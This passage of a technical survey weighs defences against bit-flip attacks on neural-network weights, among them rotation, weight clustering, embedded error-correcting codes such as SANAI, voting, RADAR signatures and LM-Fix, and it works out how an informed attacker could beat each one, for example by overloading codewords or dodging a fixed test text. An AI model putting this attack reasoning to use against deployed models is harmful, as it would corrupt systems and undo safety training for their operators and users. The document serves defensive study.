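This equals the original error, x·Δw, when k = √d. With 4,096 channels, that is 64 flips rather than 12,197. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for all three models, where d is the number of channels over which the defence spread the outlier. The attacker saves effort because flipping the top bit is no harder than flipping the lowest, so a few large changes take much less work than thousands of tiny ones.

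This is an idealized calculation for one linear layer, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The outlier spreads evenly over all d channels.
- The attacker can find enough weights that move in the right direction. This is easy to satisfy. Flipping the top bit lowers a weight that is zero or positive and raises a negative one, so about half of the 4,096 candidates should qualify.
- A top-bit flip moves a rotated weight as far as it moved an original one. This is less certain, because rotation can narrow the range of the weights. If the range halves, the attacker needs 128 flips instead of 64.

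The altered weights also multiply the ordinary signals, which adds noise. This would be a problem for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but not for one who wants the model to collapse. The attacker may need fewer than √d flips, since the original failures raised perplexity far above 100 and a smaller error might be enough.

Keeping Q secret would probably not help much. A weight's gradient is the signal it multiplies times the effect on the error of the output it feeds into. An attacker who has the gradients, such as Liu and Chen's grey-box attacker, can therefore work out which weight changes add up without seeing Q.

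No published attack seems to have tried this. Progressive bit search comes closest, and 100 of its flips left the rotated Llama-2-7B's perplexity at 5.3, which is some evidence against the calculation. However, the search doesn't look ahead, so nothing steers it toward putting 64 flips on one output if the first few do almost nothing.

In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) confined the same search to the first layer of a small digit-reading network. The confined search needed over 50 fewer flips than the unrestricted one to bring accuracy down to 20%. The unrestricted search had spent nearly all its flips on the last layer, where each one seemed the most damaging choice at the time.

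A simple test of the calculation would be to flip the aligned bits for the three known failures and measure perplexity. Liu and Chen say that their counts are not a lower bound for every attack. Until someone runs the test, about 20 to 60 is a better working estimate of the white-box multiplier for these failures than several thousand.

That would still be a very good result for so little storage. Majority voting would need 127 copies of the weights to force an attacker to make 64 flips, and duplicating neurons 64 times would take at least 64 times the space.

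The estimate applies only to the 8-bit weights, not to the scales. The rotation also adds six bytes of data for each input channel, which record the order of the channels, how deeply to mix them and their signs. An error in the stored order could send a strong signal to the wrong place and disturb every output of the layer. An operator could protect this data by storing copies, which would take little space.

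### Binary and clustered weights

Rotation evens out the signals, but defences for image classifiers have more often been designed to even out the weights, which means training the network differently from the start.

Progressive bit search tends to pick weights near zero and make them very large. In an 8-bit layer, flipping the top bit turns a 0 into −128, at the edge of the range. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two ways to prevent this. The first is to use binary weights, where each weight is a single bit that stands for plus or minus a shared value. A flip then reverses the weight's sign but can't change its magnitude.

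Their second method, piece-wise clustering, keeps the 8-bit format. A training penalty pulls the positive weights in each layer toward one value and the negative weights toward another. If those values were 64 and −64, flipping the top bit of a 64 would give −64, which is no larger in magnitude than the weights around it.

He and colleagues report that the attack then needed up to 19.3 times as many flips on ResNet-20, a small classifier with ten classes, and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11. The VGG-11 multiplier is hard to rely on because, as Hector and colleagues point out, the same paper gives two very different average flip counts for the unprotected model, 16.4 and 56.6. If the multiplier was calculated from the lower average, using the higher one would reduce it to about 139. Hector and colleagues reran the original code and got results near 56. The attack needed only 10 flips on the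 trained model that He and colleagues later released, but that model is unusual because each layer has one weight near 3 in size while all the others are close to zero.

Better attacks reduced the multiplier on ResNet-20 as well. *T-BFA* (2020) describes a variant of progressive bit search that makes the model assign every image to one class the attacker chooses. Only a tenth of the test images belong to that class, so overall accuracy collapses to 10%, the same as guessing. On an unprotected ResNet-20, the attack needed 5.2 bit flips on average, compared with 28 for the older search. Clustering raised that average to only 5.6, and binary weights raised it to 35.5.

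Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, conclude from this attack that binary weights are ineffective. That seems too harsh, since the attacker still has to flip nearly seven times as many bits, but "ineffective" fairly describes how clustering did in this test. Using binary weights lowers the network's accuracy by 3.7 points.

Two other attacks got past clustering. *ZeBRA* (2021) describes an attack that needs no real images and that outperformed progressive bit search on clustered versions of ResNet-20. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports that clustering did not stop accuracy loss or targeted errors in a ResNet-32.

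Binary weights did stop the backdoor attack in the Rowhammer study, partly because they make the model small. The attack can flip no more bits than the model has pages of memory, and a binary model fills far fewer pages. This protection depends on the attack's physical limits, and according to the study, binary networks may still be vulnerable to methods without those limits.

Clustering looks more effective when the attacker has to leave most answers intact. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) choose which bits to flip by solving a single optimization problem with a cap on the number of flips, instead of picking bits one after another. They tested attacks that make the network misread one chosen image and attacks that plant a backdoor. The table combines their results on ResNet-18 with those of *T-BFA* on ResNet-20.

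| Defence | Goal | Reported by | Flips without → with | Multiplier | Accuracy before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary weights | All images to one class | *T-BFA* | 5.2 → 35.5 | 6.8 | 91.9% → 88.2% |
| Clustering | All images to one class | *T-BFA* | 5.2 → 5.6 | 1.1 | 91.9% → 91.3% |
| Clustering | One image misread | Bai and colleagues | 7.4 → 51.1 | 6.9 | 69.5% → 63.6% |
| Clustering | Backdoor | Bai and colleagues | 3.4 → 63.6 | 19 | 69.5% → 63.6% |
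| Double width | One image misread | Bai and colleagues | 7.4 → 8.5 | 1.2 | 69.5% → 71.4% |
| Double width | Backdoor | Bai and colleagues | 3.4 → 11.0 | 3.2 | 69.5% → 71.4% |

Clustering multiplied the number of flips an attacker needs by 19, but it lowered accuracy by almost six points, even without an attack. On a smaller network with ten classes, it lowered accuracy by only about one point but helped less, multiplying the flips needed by 3.4 for the single image and 2.2 for the backdoor.

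Small multipliers also need some caution because networks differ so much by chance. Hector and colleagues trained ResNet-20 five times with different random starting weights and no defence. The average number of flips needed for collapse ranged from 7.0 to 27.4, almost a fourfold difference. A study that compares one protected network with one unprotected network could therefore find a multiplier of two or three by chance.

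The range also depends on the damage threshold. Hector and colleagues' five VGG-11 networks needed 43 to 113 flips to fall to 11% accuracy, but only 13 to 20 to fall to 25%. Most of the flips, and most of the variation between networks, came after accuracy had fallen to 25%, when the networks were already useless.

### Clipping the weights

Stutz and colleagues cap the size of the weights during training. Smaller weights suffer smaller errors, but this doesn't help by itself because the useful signal shrinks too. In one of their examples, the average error relative to the size of the weights even increased.

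The cap helps because training rewards a classifier for confident answers, which require large differences between class scores. A network without large weights can only produce those differences by adding up many small contributions. With a cap of 0.1, the network learned to spread its decisions over more weights. The weights in some layers were five times smaller than usual and fewer of them were zero, yet the network was about as confident as before.

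Stutz and colleagues then tested a white-box attacker who could flip up to 320 bits, at most one per weight. An ordinary network with ten classes made errors on more than 90% of images, which is no better than guessing. Clipping combined with training on deliberately chosen bit errors held the error rate to 26.22%. Clipping alone did worse, although they call it a surprisingly strong baseline.

Hector and colleagues' unprotected ResNet-20 and VGG-11 networks collapsed after 7 to 113 flips on average, so the multiplier on the number of flips needed for collapse is probably at least three and may be much higher. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ.

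Training on bit errors worked for Stutz and colleagues, although Rakin and colleagues' one-flip version did not. Stutz and colleagues use a faster attack that follows the gradient to adjust many weights at once, then keeps only the most important changes, up to the allowed number of flips. This exposes the network to many more combinations of errors during training.

Their design also quantizes everything, including the biases and normalization values that other defences leave unquantized, so a single bit flip in those parts can't cause the enormous changes possible in a 32-bit value.

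Smaller choices about the number format, such as how weights are scaled, can also matter. With random errors in 0.05% of bits, a network that used one scale for all its layers misclassified 86% of images, while one with a separate scale for each layer misclassified 5.5%. A shared scale has to cover the largest weight in the network, so one flip can push a weight in a layer with smaller weights far outside its normal range. Both networks were about equally accurate without errors, so an operator who checked only error-free accuracy would not notice the difference.

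"Clipping" can also mean capping a model's internal signals while it runs. *Ranger*, a defence that *RangeGuard* (2026) summarizes, records the normal range of the signals in each layer and suppresses values outside it. This limits how far one large error can spread, but it doesn't spread the model's influence over more weights. The aligned flips in the calculation for rotated models might pass such a check if each output they change has a wide normal range.

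### Wider networks

Making a network wider is the simplest way to give it more weights. The earlier comparisons of large and small networks suggested that this gives little protection. Bai and colleagues found a modest benefit in 8-bit networks attacked for narrower goals. Doubling the width multiplied the number of bit flips needed for the attack by 1.2 to 3.2 across two networks and two goals, and it made the networks more accurate.

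Widening a network is inefficient if protection is the only aim. Doubling the width takes nearly four times the space, whereas triplication with voting takes three times the space and can double the number of bit flips an attacker needs for any goal. Extra width may still be worth having for accuracy, but clipping and rotation give more protection using the weights a network already has.

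## Tests of error-correcting codes built into the weights

Rotation and clipping reduce the damage one wrong bit can do, whereas an error-correcting code repairs wrong bits before the model uses them. To do this, the code needs extra check bits. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017) reports that these usually add 10 to 20% to storage, and they also slow down the loading of a model. Designers have therefore tried to store the check bits inside the weights, in bits that the network doesn't need.

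### From weight nulling to E3-CODE

Qin and colleagues shortened each weight from 16 bits to 15 and used the freed bit to make the number of 1s even. If the machine later reads an odd number of 1s, the weight contains an error, and the machine sets it to zero, a method they called weight nulling. Zero is a reasonable guess because most trained weights are close to it. With weight nulling, a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes kept 95% of its accuracy at up to 100 random errors per 100,000 bits, compared with 2 per 100,000 without it.

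The method protects much less against flips chosen by an attacker. Two flips in the same weight keep the number of 1s even, so they go undetected, and nulling can therefore at most double the number of flips needed. An attacker can also delete a whole weight by flipping any one of its bits. In a language model with super weights, deleting them is enough to ruin the model.

Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, stored an error-correcting code in the weights' spare bits. An 8-bit weight between −64 and 63 has two identical top bits, so one of them is spare. Over 99% of the weights in the classifiers they examined lie in this range. They retrained each network so that the first seven weights in every block of eight always fall within it, which freed seven bits per block for the check bits of a SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting)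 code. With random errors in one bit per thousand, ResNet-18 lost 3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 73 points without protection.

Three-bit errors cause wrong corrections more often in this code than in the 72-bit version of SECDED. The 64-bit codeword uses all 64 seven-bit signatures that have an odd number of 1s, so any three wrong bits make the decoder flip a fourth, correct bit. In the 72-bit version, this happens in about 56% of cases.

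Later schemes tolerated more errors. In 2022, *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* reported a method that needs no retraining and withstands, on average, 15 times the error rate that the in-place code does. In *NN-ECC* (2024), Ahmed, Hemaram and Tahoori embedded a code by training the network on several tasks at once. When clustered errors hit 6% of the bits in eight classifiers, E3-CODE (Kamineni and colleagues, 2026) kept an average of 72% of the original accuracy, compared with 94% for a stronger version, E3-CODE-H, and 1% for weight nulling.

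Those averages come from Rahaman and colleagues, whose own scheme, SANAI, kept 97%. The comparison probably favors SANAI, because its general fault model puts no errors in the layers that hold the check bits. Two of SANAI's designers also worked on E3-CODE. These error rates don't show how many flips an attacker would need, because nobody chose the flipped bits to do damage.

Another way to save space is to protect only the bits that matter most. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, chose these bits with reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. Galil and colleagues found that protecting 0.001% of the weights halved the effect of progressive bit search on two ResNets, and that protecting 1% stopped the attack on every model they tried. But an attacker who knows which weights are protected can search the other 99%.

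### How SANAI works

SANAI combines selective protection with a stronger code and a secret key. Preparing a model takes four steps:

1. Rank the layers. For an image classifier, the operator flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. The most fragile layers get protection until they make up a chosen share of the model, usually 10 to 40%.
2. Encode the high-order bits. The code covers only the top three to five bits of each weight in those layers. If it covers four, a flip in any other bit moves the weight by at most 8 of its 256 steps.
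3. Hide the check bits. They go into the low-order bits of the remaining, more robust layers, called carriers. The key determines how to write and read them.
4. Scatter the weights over different codewords by keyed interleaving, using the same key.

To load the model, the machine uses the key to recover the check bits and regroup the weights. It then decodes each codeword and puts the repaired high-order bits back into place.

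Language models need a different ranking. Rahaman and colleagues tested Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. When they ranked its layers by the size of their weights, they missed a small layer that the attack targeted, and ten flips raised perplexity from about 18 to 1,294, the same as without SANAI. When they instead ranked the layers by multiplying each weight by its gradient, they selected that layer, and the code repaired all the damage.

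The stronger of SANAI's two codes can correct up to 12 flipped bits per codeword (t = 12). In the language-model tests, each codeword holds the top four bits of 12 weights, or 48 data bits. Only 12 of these are sign bits, so the decoder can repair any attack on sign bits alone. The same is true of any other single bit position that the code covers. This guarantee depends on each codeword holding no more than 12 weights. If the code covers only three bits per weight, 48 data bits span 16 weights, and 13 sign flips in one codeword exceed the limit.

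The scheme doesn't enlarge the file, but it uses up much of the carriers' precision. Each codeword stores 88 check bits, or about seven for every protected weight. Protecting 40% of a model therefore fills almost five of the eight bits in every carrier weight, and fitting five check bits into one weight can shift its value by up to 16 steps. Rahaman and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy from this. But with four bits encoded per weight, the carriers run out of room when about 41% of the model is protected, and further check bits have to go into the protected layers themselves. Models with 4-bit weights don't have enough room for the scheme.

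The team chose this code to resist random errors, for which the share of a codeword that can be corrected matters most. In one test, a code that repairs up to 20 errors in 255 bits did slightly worse than one that repairs up to 12 in 127. The ranking would reverse against an attacker who targets one codeword, who would need 21 flips to defeat the first code but only 13 to defeat the second.

### The same flips in two layouts

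The clearest evidence for scattering comes from a controlled comparison. Rahaman and colleagues used progressive bit search to choose 500 bit flips in ResNet-18, then applied the same flips to two protected versions of the model that differed only in which weights shared a codeword. Both versions protected 10% of the model with SANAI's lighter code, which repairs four errors among 24 weights.

With neighbouring weights grouped together, 22 codewords received more errors than the code could repair, and one received 14. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, the same as guessing among ten classes. With keyed grouping no codeword received more than three errors, and accuracy was 94.9%. The team repeated the comparison on five other combinations of model and task:

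| Model | Classes | Accuracy, neighbours grouped | Accuracy, keyed grouping | Codewords beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 10.1% | 94.9% | 22 → 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 35.0% | 94.8% | 14 → 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 1.2% | 75.5% | 26 → 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.9% | 75.8% | 49 → 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 14 → 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 1.7% | 81.9% | 9 → 5 |

The last row contains a mistake somewhere. It lists five codewords as beyond repair with keyed grouping, but the same record shows at most two errors in any codeword, and the code can repair up to four per codeword.

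Since the flips were identical, only the grouping can explain the difference in accuracy. But the attacker chose the flips without considering the grouping or the key. The experiment therefore measures how well scattering works against an attacker who doesn't know the layout.

### When the damage lies outside the code

On ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, keyed grouping did its job and the model still failed. Rahaman and colleagues tested this case with different numbers of flips:

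| Flips | Accuracy, neighbours grouped | Accuracy, keyed grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| 250 | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

With keyed grouping, no codeword held more than two errors, so the decoder repaired every error in them. The accuracy loss came from flips in the 90% of the model that had no protection. EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, failed in much the same way on a ten-class task. After 500 flips, the decoder could still repair all of its codewords, but its accuracy was 10.3%.

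Protecting more of the model helps only if the code then covers the layer under attack. Flipping ten bits in one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 cut its score on the MMLU exam from 71% to 27%. Protecting 10% or 20% of the model left that layer uncovered, and the score stayed at 27%. Protecting 30% covered the layer, and the score returned to 71%.

These attacks were also a fairly weak test of SANAI. Across the image tests, 76 to 100% of the flips from progressive bit search landed on protected weights, where the code could repair them. An attacker who knows which layers are protected would search only the others. Rakin and colleagues needed only 13 flips to ruin an unprotected ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes. Nobody seems to have measured how many flips are needed when the most fragile tenth of the network is protected, but 500 is surely too high.

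### Attackers who know the code

Rahaman and colleagues also tested attackers with increasing knowledge of the defence, mostly on Qwen2-0.5B with 40% of the model protected. The first attacker chose its flips to damage the model's performance after repair, not before. This is a sensible way to attack a code, but the attacker could flip only sign bits. The code undid all 16,056 flips, and on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 it undid 1,174,405. The code's guarantee for sign bits already implies this result, so the test confirms that the decoder works but doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need if it could also change other bits.

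The next attacker knew the code and could flip several bits in the same weight. This attacker put 13 errors in each targeted codeword, one more than the code can repair. Rahaman and colleagues tried this against three arrangements and measured perplexity after decoding, where the normal value is 17.65:

| Errors introduced | Neighbours grouped, layout public | Keyed grouping, attacker lacks key | Keyed grouping, attacker has key |
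|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without SANAI, 26 flips raised perplexity to 11,935. With SANAI, an attacker who knows the public layout would need an estimated 600 or so errors, about 23 times as many. Rahaman and colleagues tested 260 and 650 errors but nothing in between, so their measurements put the increase for this attack between 10-fold and 25-fold.

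When the attacker lacked the key, the errors scattered so thinly that no codeword received more than three. The protection may be weaker in small layers because, according to the main description of the method, the key shuffles weights only within each layer. The first layer of the ten-class ResNet-18 has 1,728 weights, which make only 72 codewords with the lighter code. An attacker without the key who flipped roughly 80 high-order bits in that layer could expect to put five errors in one codeword.

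An attacker who had the key could overload codewords again. Rahaman and colleagues say that each error did less damage than when neighbours were grouped, and cite the results for 650 errors. Their claim holds at 260 and 650 errors but not at the other four budgets. On Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker with the key did more damage at every budget where both results are available. Scattering therefore does not reliably add protection once the attacker has the key.

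Under the definition adapted from Liu and Chen, two of these tests count as full visibility: the one with a public layout, which has no key to hide, and the one where the attacker has the key. The attacker without the key is grey-box. The attacker who optimized against the repaired model may have known everything but could flip only sign bits, so that test doesn't show how many flips an unrestricted attack would need.

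### Why 23 is probably too high

Given the code's correction limit, an attacker who sees the whole system should probably need fewer flips than these tests found. If the attacker adds 12 harmless flips to the same codeword as each of the 26 harmful ones, and the decoder leaves overloaded codewords unrepaired, the attack takes at most 26 × 13 = 338 flips. That would reduce the multiplier from 23 to at most 13.

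The extra errors must not undo much of the original damage. This should be easy, since the attacker can put them in the lowest of the four protected bits, where each error changes a weight by only 16 steps. If the check bits are writable, the attacker can put the errors there instead and leave the protected weights almost unchanged.

The team's results for smaller attacks also suggest that a better attack exists. Ten flips raised the undefended model's perplexity to 1,294. By the same calculation, 130 flips should do the same damage to the protected model, but the tested attack raised its perplexity to only about 50 with 130 errors, even with the key. That attack apparently did not start from the ten most harmful bits. Nobody has reported testing one that does, so the figure of 13 is still only a calculation.

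Both multipliers apply only to the protected layers. In the language-model tests, the code left most of the weights unprotected, along with the embeddings, the scales and the normalization values. If an attacker can collapse the model by flipping one bit in the values kept in floating point, as Guo and colleagues did with unprotected models, the multiplier for the whole model is 1, however strong the code is.

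### Errors in the check bits

The assumption that the carriers stay clean is a large one, because they make up about 80% of many of the image classifiers. Rahaman and colleagues relaxed it in one test on ResNet-18 with ten classes, where errors hit the carriers at the same rate as the protected layers:

| Share of bits wrong | Check bits scattered by key | Check bits kept in order | No protection |
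|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 12% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.8% |

The result at 12% is hard to reconcile with the code. The parent code has 127 bits, of which 77 are check bits, so a codeword with 48 data bits should have 125 bits that matter. (The 88 bits that SANAI stores probably include padding.) With 12% of them wrong, an average codeword would contain 15 errors, three more than the decoder can repair, and about three-quarters of codewords would fail. Yet the model kept most of its accuracy, perhaps because the errors affected the check bits less than the description suggests. The result at 6%, where only a few percent of codewords should fail, is easier to believe.

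Neither result covers an attacker who targets the carriers. By the published formula, the key determines whether the machine reads a carrier weight's low-order bits as they are or negates them. When it negates them, a single flip can change several check bits. For example, 00001 is read as 11111 (−1 in five bits), but if its last bit is flipped, the machine reads 00000, so all five check bits change. If all five belong to one codeword, three such flips would exceed its correction limit.

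Only some codewords would offer a good opportunity of this kind, but in those the attacker would need fewer than 13 flips. Scattering the check bits over many codewords prevents one flip from having this effect, which may partly explain why scattering helped in the test at 12%. An attacker with the key can still choose separate carrier flips that affect the same codeword.

### The decoder and the key

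All the results also assume that the attacker cannot alter the decoder or the weights it has repaired. Majority voting is similarly vulnerable to changes made after the vote. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) describes a code designed for errors in the calculation itself as well as in the stored weights. Such a code might catch some of the faults that never reach SANAI's decoder.

Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the key gives cryptographic security. Their hardware design stores the key in fuses on the chip, and they assume that the attacker can write to the memory but cannot read the key. It is therefore reasonable to treat the key as secret, but this arrangement protects the hardware checker, not the software that repairs the weights.

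The checker's secret key adds little protection. The checker combines each check bit with a secret bit so that an attacker who changes a weight can't write matching check bits. But the code is linear, so the same bit flips turn one valid codeword into another with or without the key. An attacker can therefore work out a pattern of five flips from the public code and pass the check without knowing the key. Other designers have proposed keyed checksums that detect errors but can't correct them, and these avoid the weakness if they are not linear.

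### Storage, area and speed

The strongest argument for hiding the check bits in the weights is that it saves storage. The hardware checker built by Rahaman and colleagues adds no storage because it puts its check bits in the lowest bit of most weights. They compared it with a conventional checker that keeps its check bits in separate memory, which adds 10.9% to the stored weights, or 878 megabytes for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

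They simulated the checker on a small accelerator running a classifier with about 140,000 weights. The checker increased circuit area by 0.41% and dynamic power by 0.63%, and it never made the accelerator wait. The overhead is low partly because the checker only raises an alarm, using a much weaker code with a correction limit of 2. Software must then repair the weights with the code that corrects 4 or 12 errors, which takes time proportional to the size of the model.

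The team tried a version that repairs errors in hardware and rejected it. It needed a buffer as large as the whole weight file. When a block contained three errors, one more than the code can repair, the circuit miscorrected it 47% of the time. The 0.41% overhead therefore covers only fast detection, and the overhead of detection and repair together is higher.

An operator with spare storage can avoid hiding check bits by using *DeepNcode* (2024), which replaces the usual two's complement format with an encoding in which valid weight values are several bit flips apart. In one example, a change that normally takes one flip takes seven. The increase comes from the code, so a more efficient search for target bits cannot remove it. Each weight is also encoded separately, so damaged weights don't share one correction limit as they do in SANAI, which needs a secret key to cover that weakness. The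 guarantee applies only to the values the operator encodes.

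## Tests of copies, voting and repair from a clean version

An operator with memory to spare can store plain copies of the weights instead of using a code. Three copies of an 8-billion-weight model in 8-bit form take 24 gigabytes instead of 8, and a computer that compares all three copies every time it uses a weight must read three times as much data. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) calls double and triple copies impractical at large scale. Researchers have therefore tested voting on small parts of a model, or replaced the extra copies with methods that detect and repair errors.

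### Three copies of the most sensitive values

The most complete test of voting is in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University (Abumandour, 2024). Abumandour used an early form of CoarseHammer to attack the biases and other high-precision values of small quantized networks. One target was DenseNet121, an image classifier with ten classes. Its high-precision values fill only 41 of its roughly 7,300 kilobytes, but a median of 14 random bit flips in them lowered its accuracy from about 85% to 10%, the level of guessing.

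Abumandour's remedy was to keep three copies of these values. Each time the network runs, the program fetches all three, takes the majority and overwrites any copy that disagrees. The extra copies added about 1% to the storage of DenseNet121 and 8.2% in the worst of the six networks. On a simulated low-power chip, voting slowed the networks by 0.3% on average. Abumandour then flipped 32 random bits, spread over all three copies, and counted how often a network lost at least a tenth of its accuracy in 1,000 runs:

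| Network | High-precision values | Runs damaged, one copy | Runs damaged, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 41 KB | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| DS-CNN (spoken words) | 2.3 KB | 100% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 1.4 KB | 100% | 0.4% |
| AutoEncoder (machine noises) | 6.5 KB | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| MobileNetV1 | 10.6 KB | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 111 KB | 52.8% | 0.0% |

With random flips, voting fails only when two flips hit the same bit in different copies. For DenseNet121 that should happen in about one run in 1,000, so the seven failures are more than chance would explain. The vote or the flips may have worked slightly differently than described.

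Voting helps far more against blind flips than against aimed ones. A blind attacker would need roughly 3,750 flips before 14 bits of DenseNet121 were wrong in two of the three copies, about 270 times as many as without voting. An attacker who can flip matching bits needs only 28, twice as many as without voting. This attacker needs to know where the copies are but doesn't have to read the weights, because most sets of about 14 positions will work. In three of the other networks, Abumandour found single bits in the high-precision values that could ruin the model. An attacker who knows those bits needs two flips, one in each of two copies.

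Abumandour also considers five copies. For ResNet-50, in memory where each bit flips with a probability of one in 1,000, the estimated chance of a successful attack falls from about one in 1,000 to one in a million. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs only one more flip for each bit they want to change than with three copies.

Overwriting the copy that disagrees with the other two limits the attacker's time, as scrubbing does, because both flips have to land between two runs. Those runs may be a fraction of a second apart on a busy device and hours apart on an idle one. But if the attacker makes both flips in time, the program overwrites the one correct copy, and from then on all three hold the wrong value.

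The defence does not cover the 8-bit weights. Abumandour says it gives no protection against attackers who search those weights with full knowledge of the system, and leaves it to future work to find the critical bits in those weights in advance and copy them too.

### Copying critical weights, or training several models

Galil and colleagues similarly proposed copying only the sign bits of the weights their attack ranks highest. Two extra copies of every sign bit would add 25% to the size of an 8-bit model, but copying the sign bits of only 1% of the weights would add 0.25%. Their experiment assumed that protected weights could not change, so it tested which weights to protect but not the copies themselves. The table gives the average share of accuracy lost when progressive bit search could make up to ten flips.

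| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% | 1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 41% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44% |

The paper describes protecting 1% as enough to stop the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. The choice of weights to protect matters. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting a random 20% of the sign bits barely helped. These results don't show how many flips an attacker would need against replicated weights, because real copies, unlike protected bits, can change.

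Another option is to train several models separately and let them vote on each answer, which multiplies storage and computation by the number of models. Against three models, the attacker usually has to ruin two. If each takes 13 bit flips, as ResNet-18 did, the total is 26, so the attack again needs about twice as many flips. Separately trained models have their critical bits in different places, so the attacker can't reuse one list of targets, but an attacker who sees the whole system can run the search twice.

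Even that small gain depends on the models sharing no parts. Engineers who build all three on the same frozen public network may keep only one copy of its layers in memory, and then one bit flip damages all three models. The classifiers in Aegis failed together for this reason.

Nobody seems to have measured how many bit flips it takes to defeat an ensemble of separately trained models. DeepDyve is fairly close to such an ensemble, since it uses a second network to check the first one's answers. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports that DeepDyve adds 9.1% more computation, but not how many flips are needed to defeat it.

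### Checking without a clean version

A check takes much less storage than a copy because it only has to detect a change. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) describes one for 8-bit image classifiers. The machine groups weights that lie far apart, adds up each group and stores two bits of the total, the ones worth 128 and 256, as a signature. Flipping one weight's top bit changes the total by 128, which always changes the signature. Two such flips in the same direction change the total by 256, which also changes the signature, but two in opposite directions cancel out. The machine therefore uses a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight, and an attacker without the key can't tell which pairs of flips will cancel.

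When a group's signature doesn't match the stored one, RADAR sets that whole group of weights to zero. Ten bit flips chosen by progressive bit search cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average and brought accuracy back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights, or 60.7% with groups of 512. The larger groups needed 5.6 kilobytes of signatures, and checking them added 1.8% to the running time.

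Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the key. This attacker added ten flips meant to cancel the original ten's effect on the signature, which worked well when the groups held neighbouring weights but not when they held scattered ones. The attacker could also flip the second-highest bit instead of the top one, but needed about 30 flips rather than 10 to do similar damage to the smaller ResNet-20. A third signature bit catches those flips as well.

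An attacker who has the key should do much better, although the team did not test this case. For each harmful flip, the attacker can add a second flip in the same group to restore the group's total, so ten harmful flips take at most 20 flips in all. The attacker can also exploit the repair, as with weight nulling, but here one detected flip makes the machine delete up to 512 weights.

Abumandour tested a simpler check for 32-bit floating-point models. The program records the smallest and largest weights, and if it later finds a weight outside that range, it resets that weight's top exponent bit to 0. In the AutoEncoder, the share of weights in which one bit flip could halve the accuracy fell from 31% to 0.3%. Across the six networks, the check increased running time by an average of 2.5%. An attacker who sees the whole system can still use flips that keep weights within the range, or change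 the recorded limits.

### Restoring the original weights

A program can also compare a hash of the weights with a trusted reference and reload the weights if the two differ. *BridgeHammer* (2026), which describes a Rowhammer backdoor attack, tests the comparison step. Before each use, the program computes a 256-bit cryptographic hash of all the weights and refuses to run if it doesn't match the reference. This check needs no secret key, because even an attacker who sees the whole system has no practical way to find different weights with the same hash.

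The drawback of hashing is the delay, which was 2.4 milliseconds for a ResNet-20 of 262 kilobytes and 206 milliseconds for a ResNet-50 of 24 megabytes. At that speed, one check of an 8-gigabyte language model would take more than a minute, though faster hardware or a faster hash function would shorten the check.

LM-Fix, built by Tahmasivand and colleagues, is much faster because it tests what the model does. After each prompt, before the user sees the answer, the model processes a fixed test text, and LM-Fix compares the resulting internal signals with stored ones. In ten language models, a 200-token test text revealed between 91% and 99.8% of random single-bit flips and added 1 to 8% to the running time. The flips it missed were mostly in low-order bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. On a 3-billion-weight Llama, LM-Fix also caught every tested attack on safety training, each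 of which flipped 5 to 25 bits.

LM-Fix repairs the damage by narrowing it down to rows and columns of a layer, then solving linear equations for the original weights. It can recover up to 50 weights per layer and is over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. It requires stored data equal to 1.9 to 5% of the model's memory.

A fixed test text is a weakness if the attacker knows it. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, point out that the text may leave some paths through the model unused. For example, in a mixture-of-experts model, an attacker could corrupt an expert that the test text never activates, and the check would pass every time. Tahmasivand and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but the attacks they tested did not try to avoid the check.

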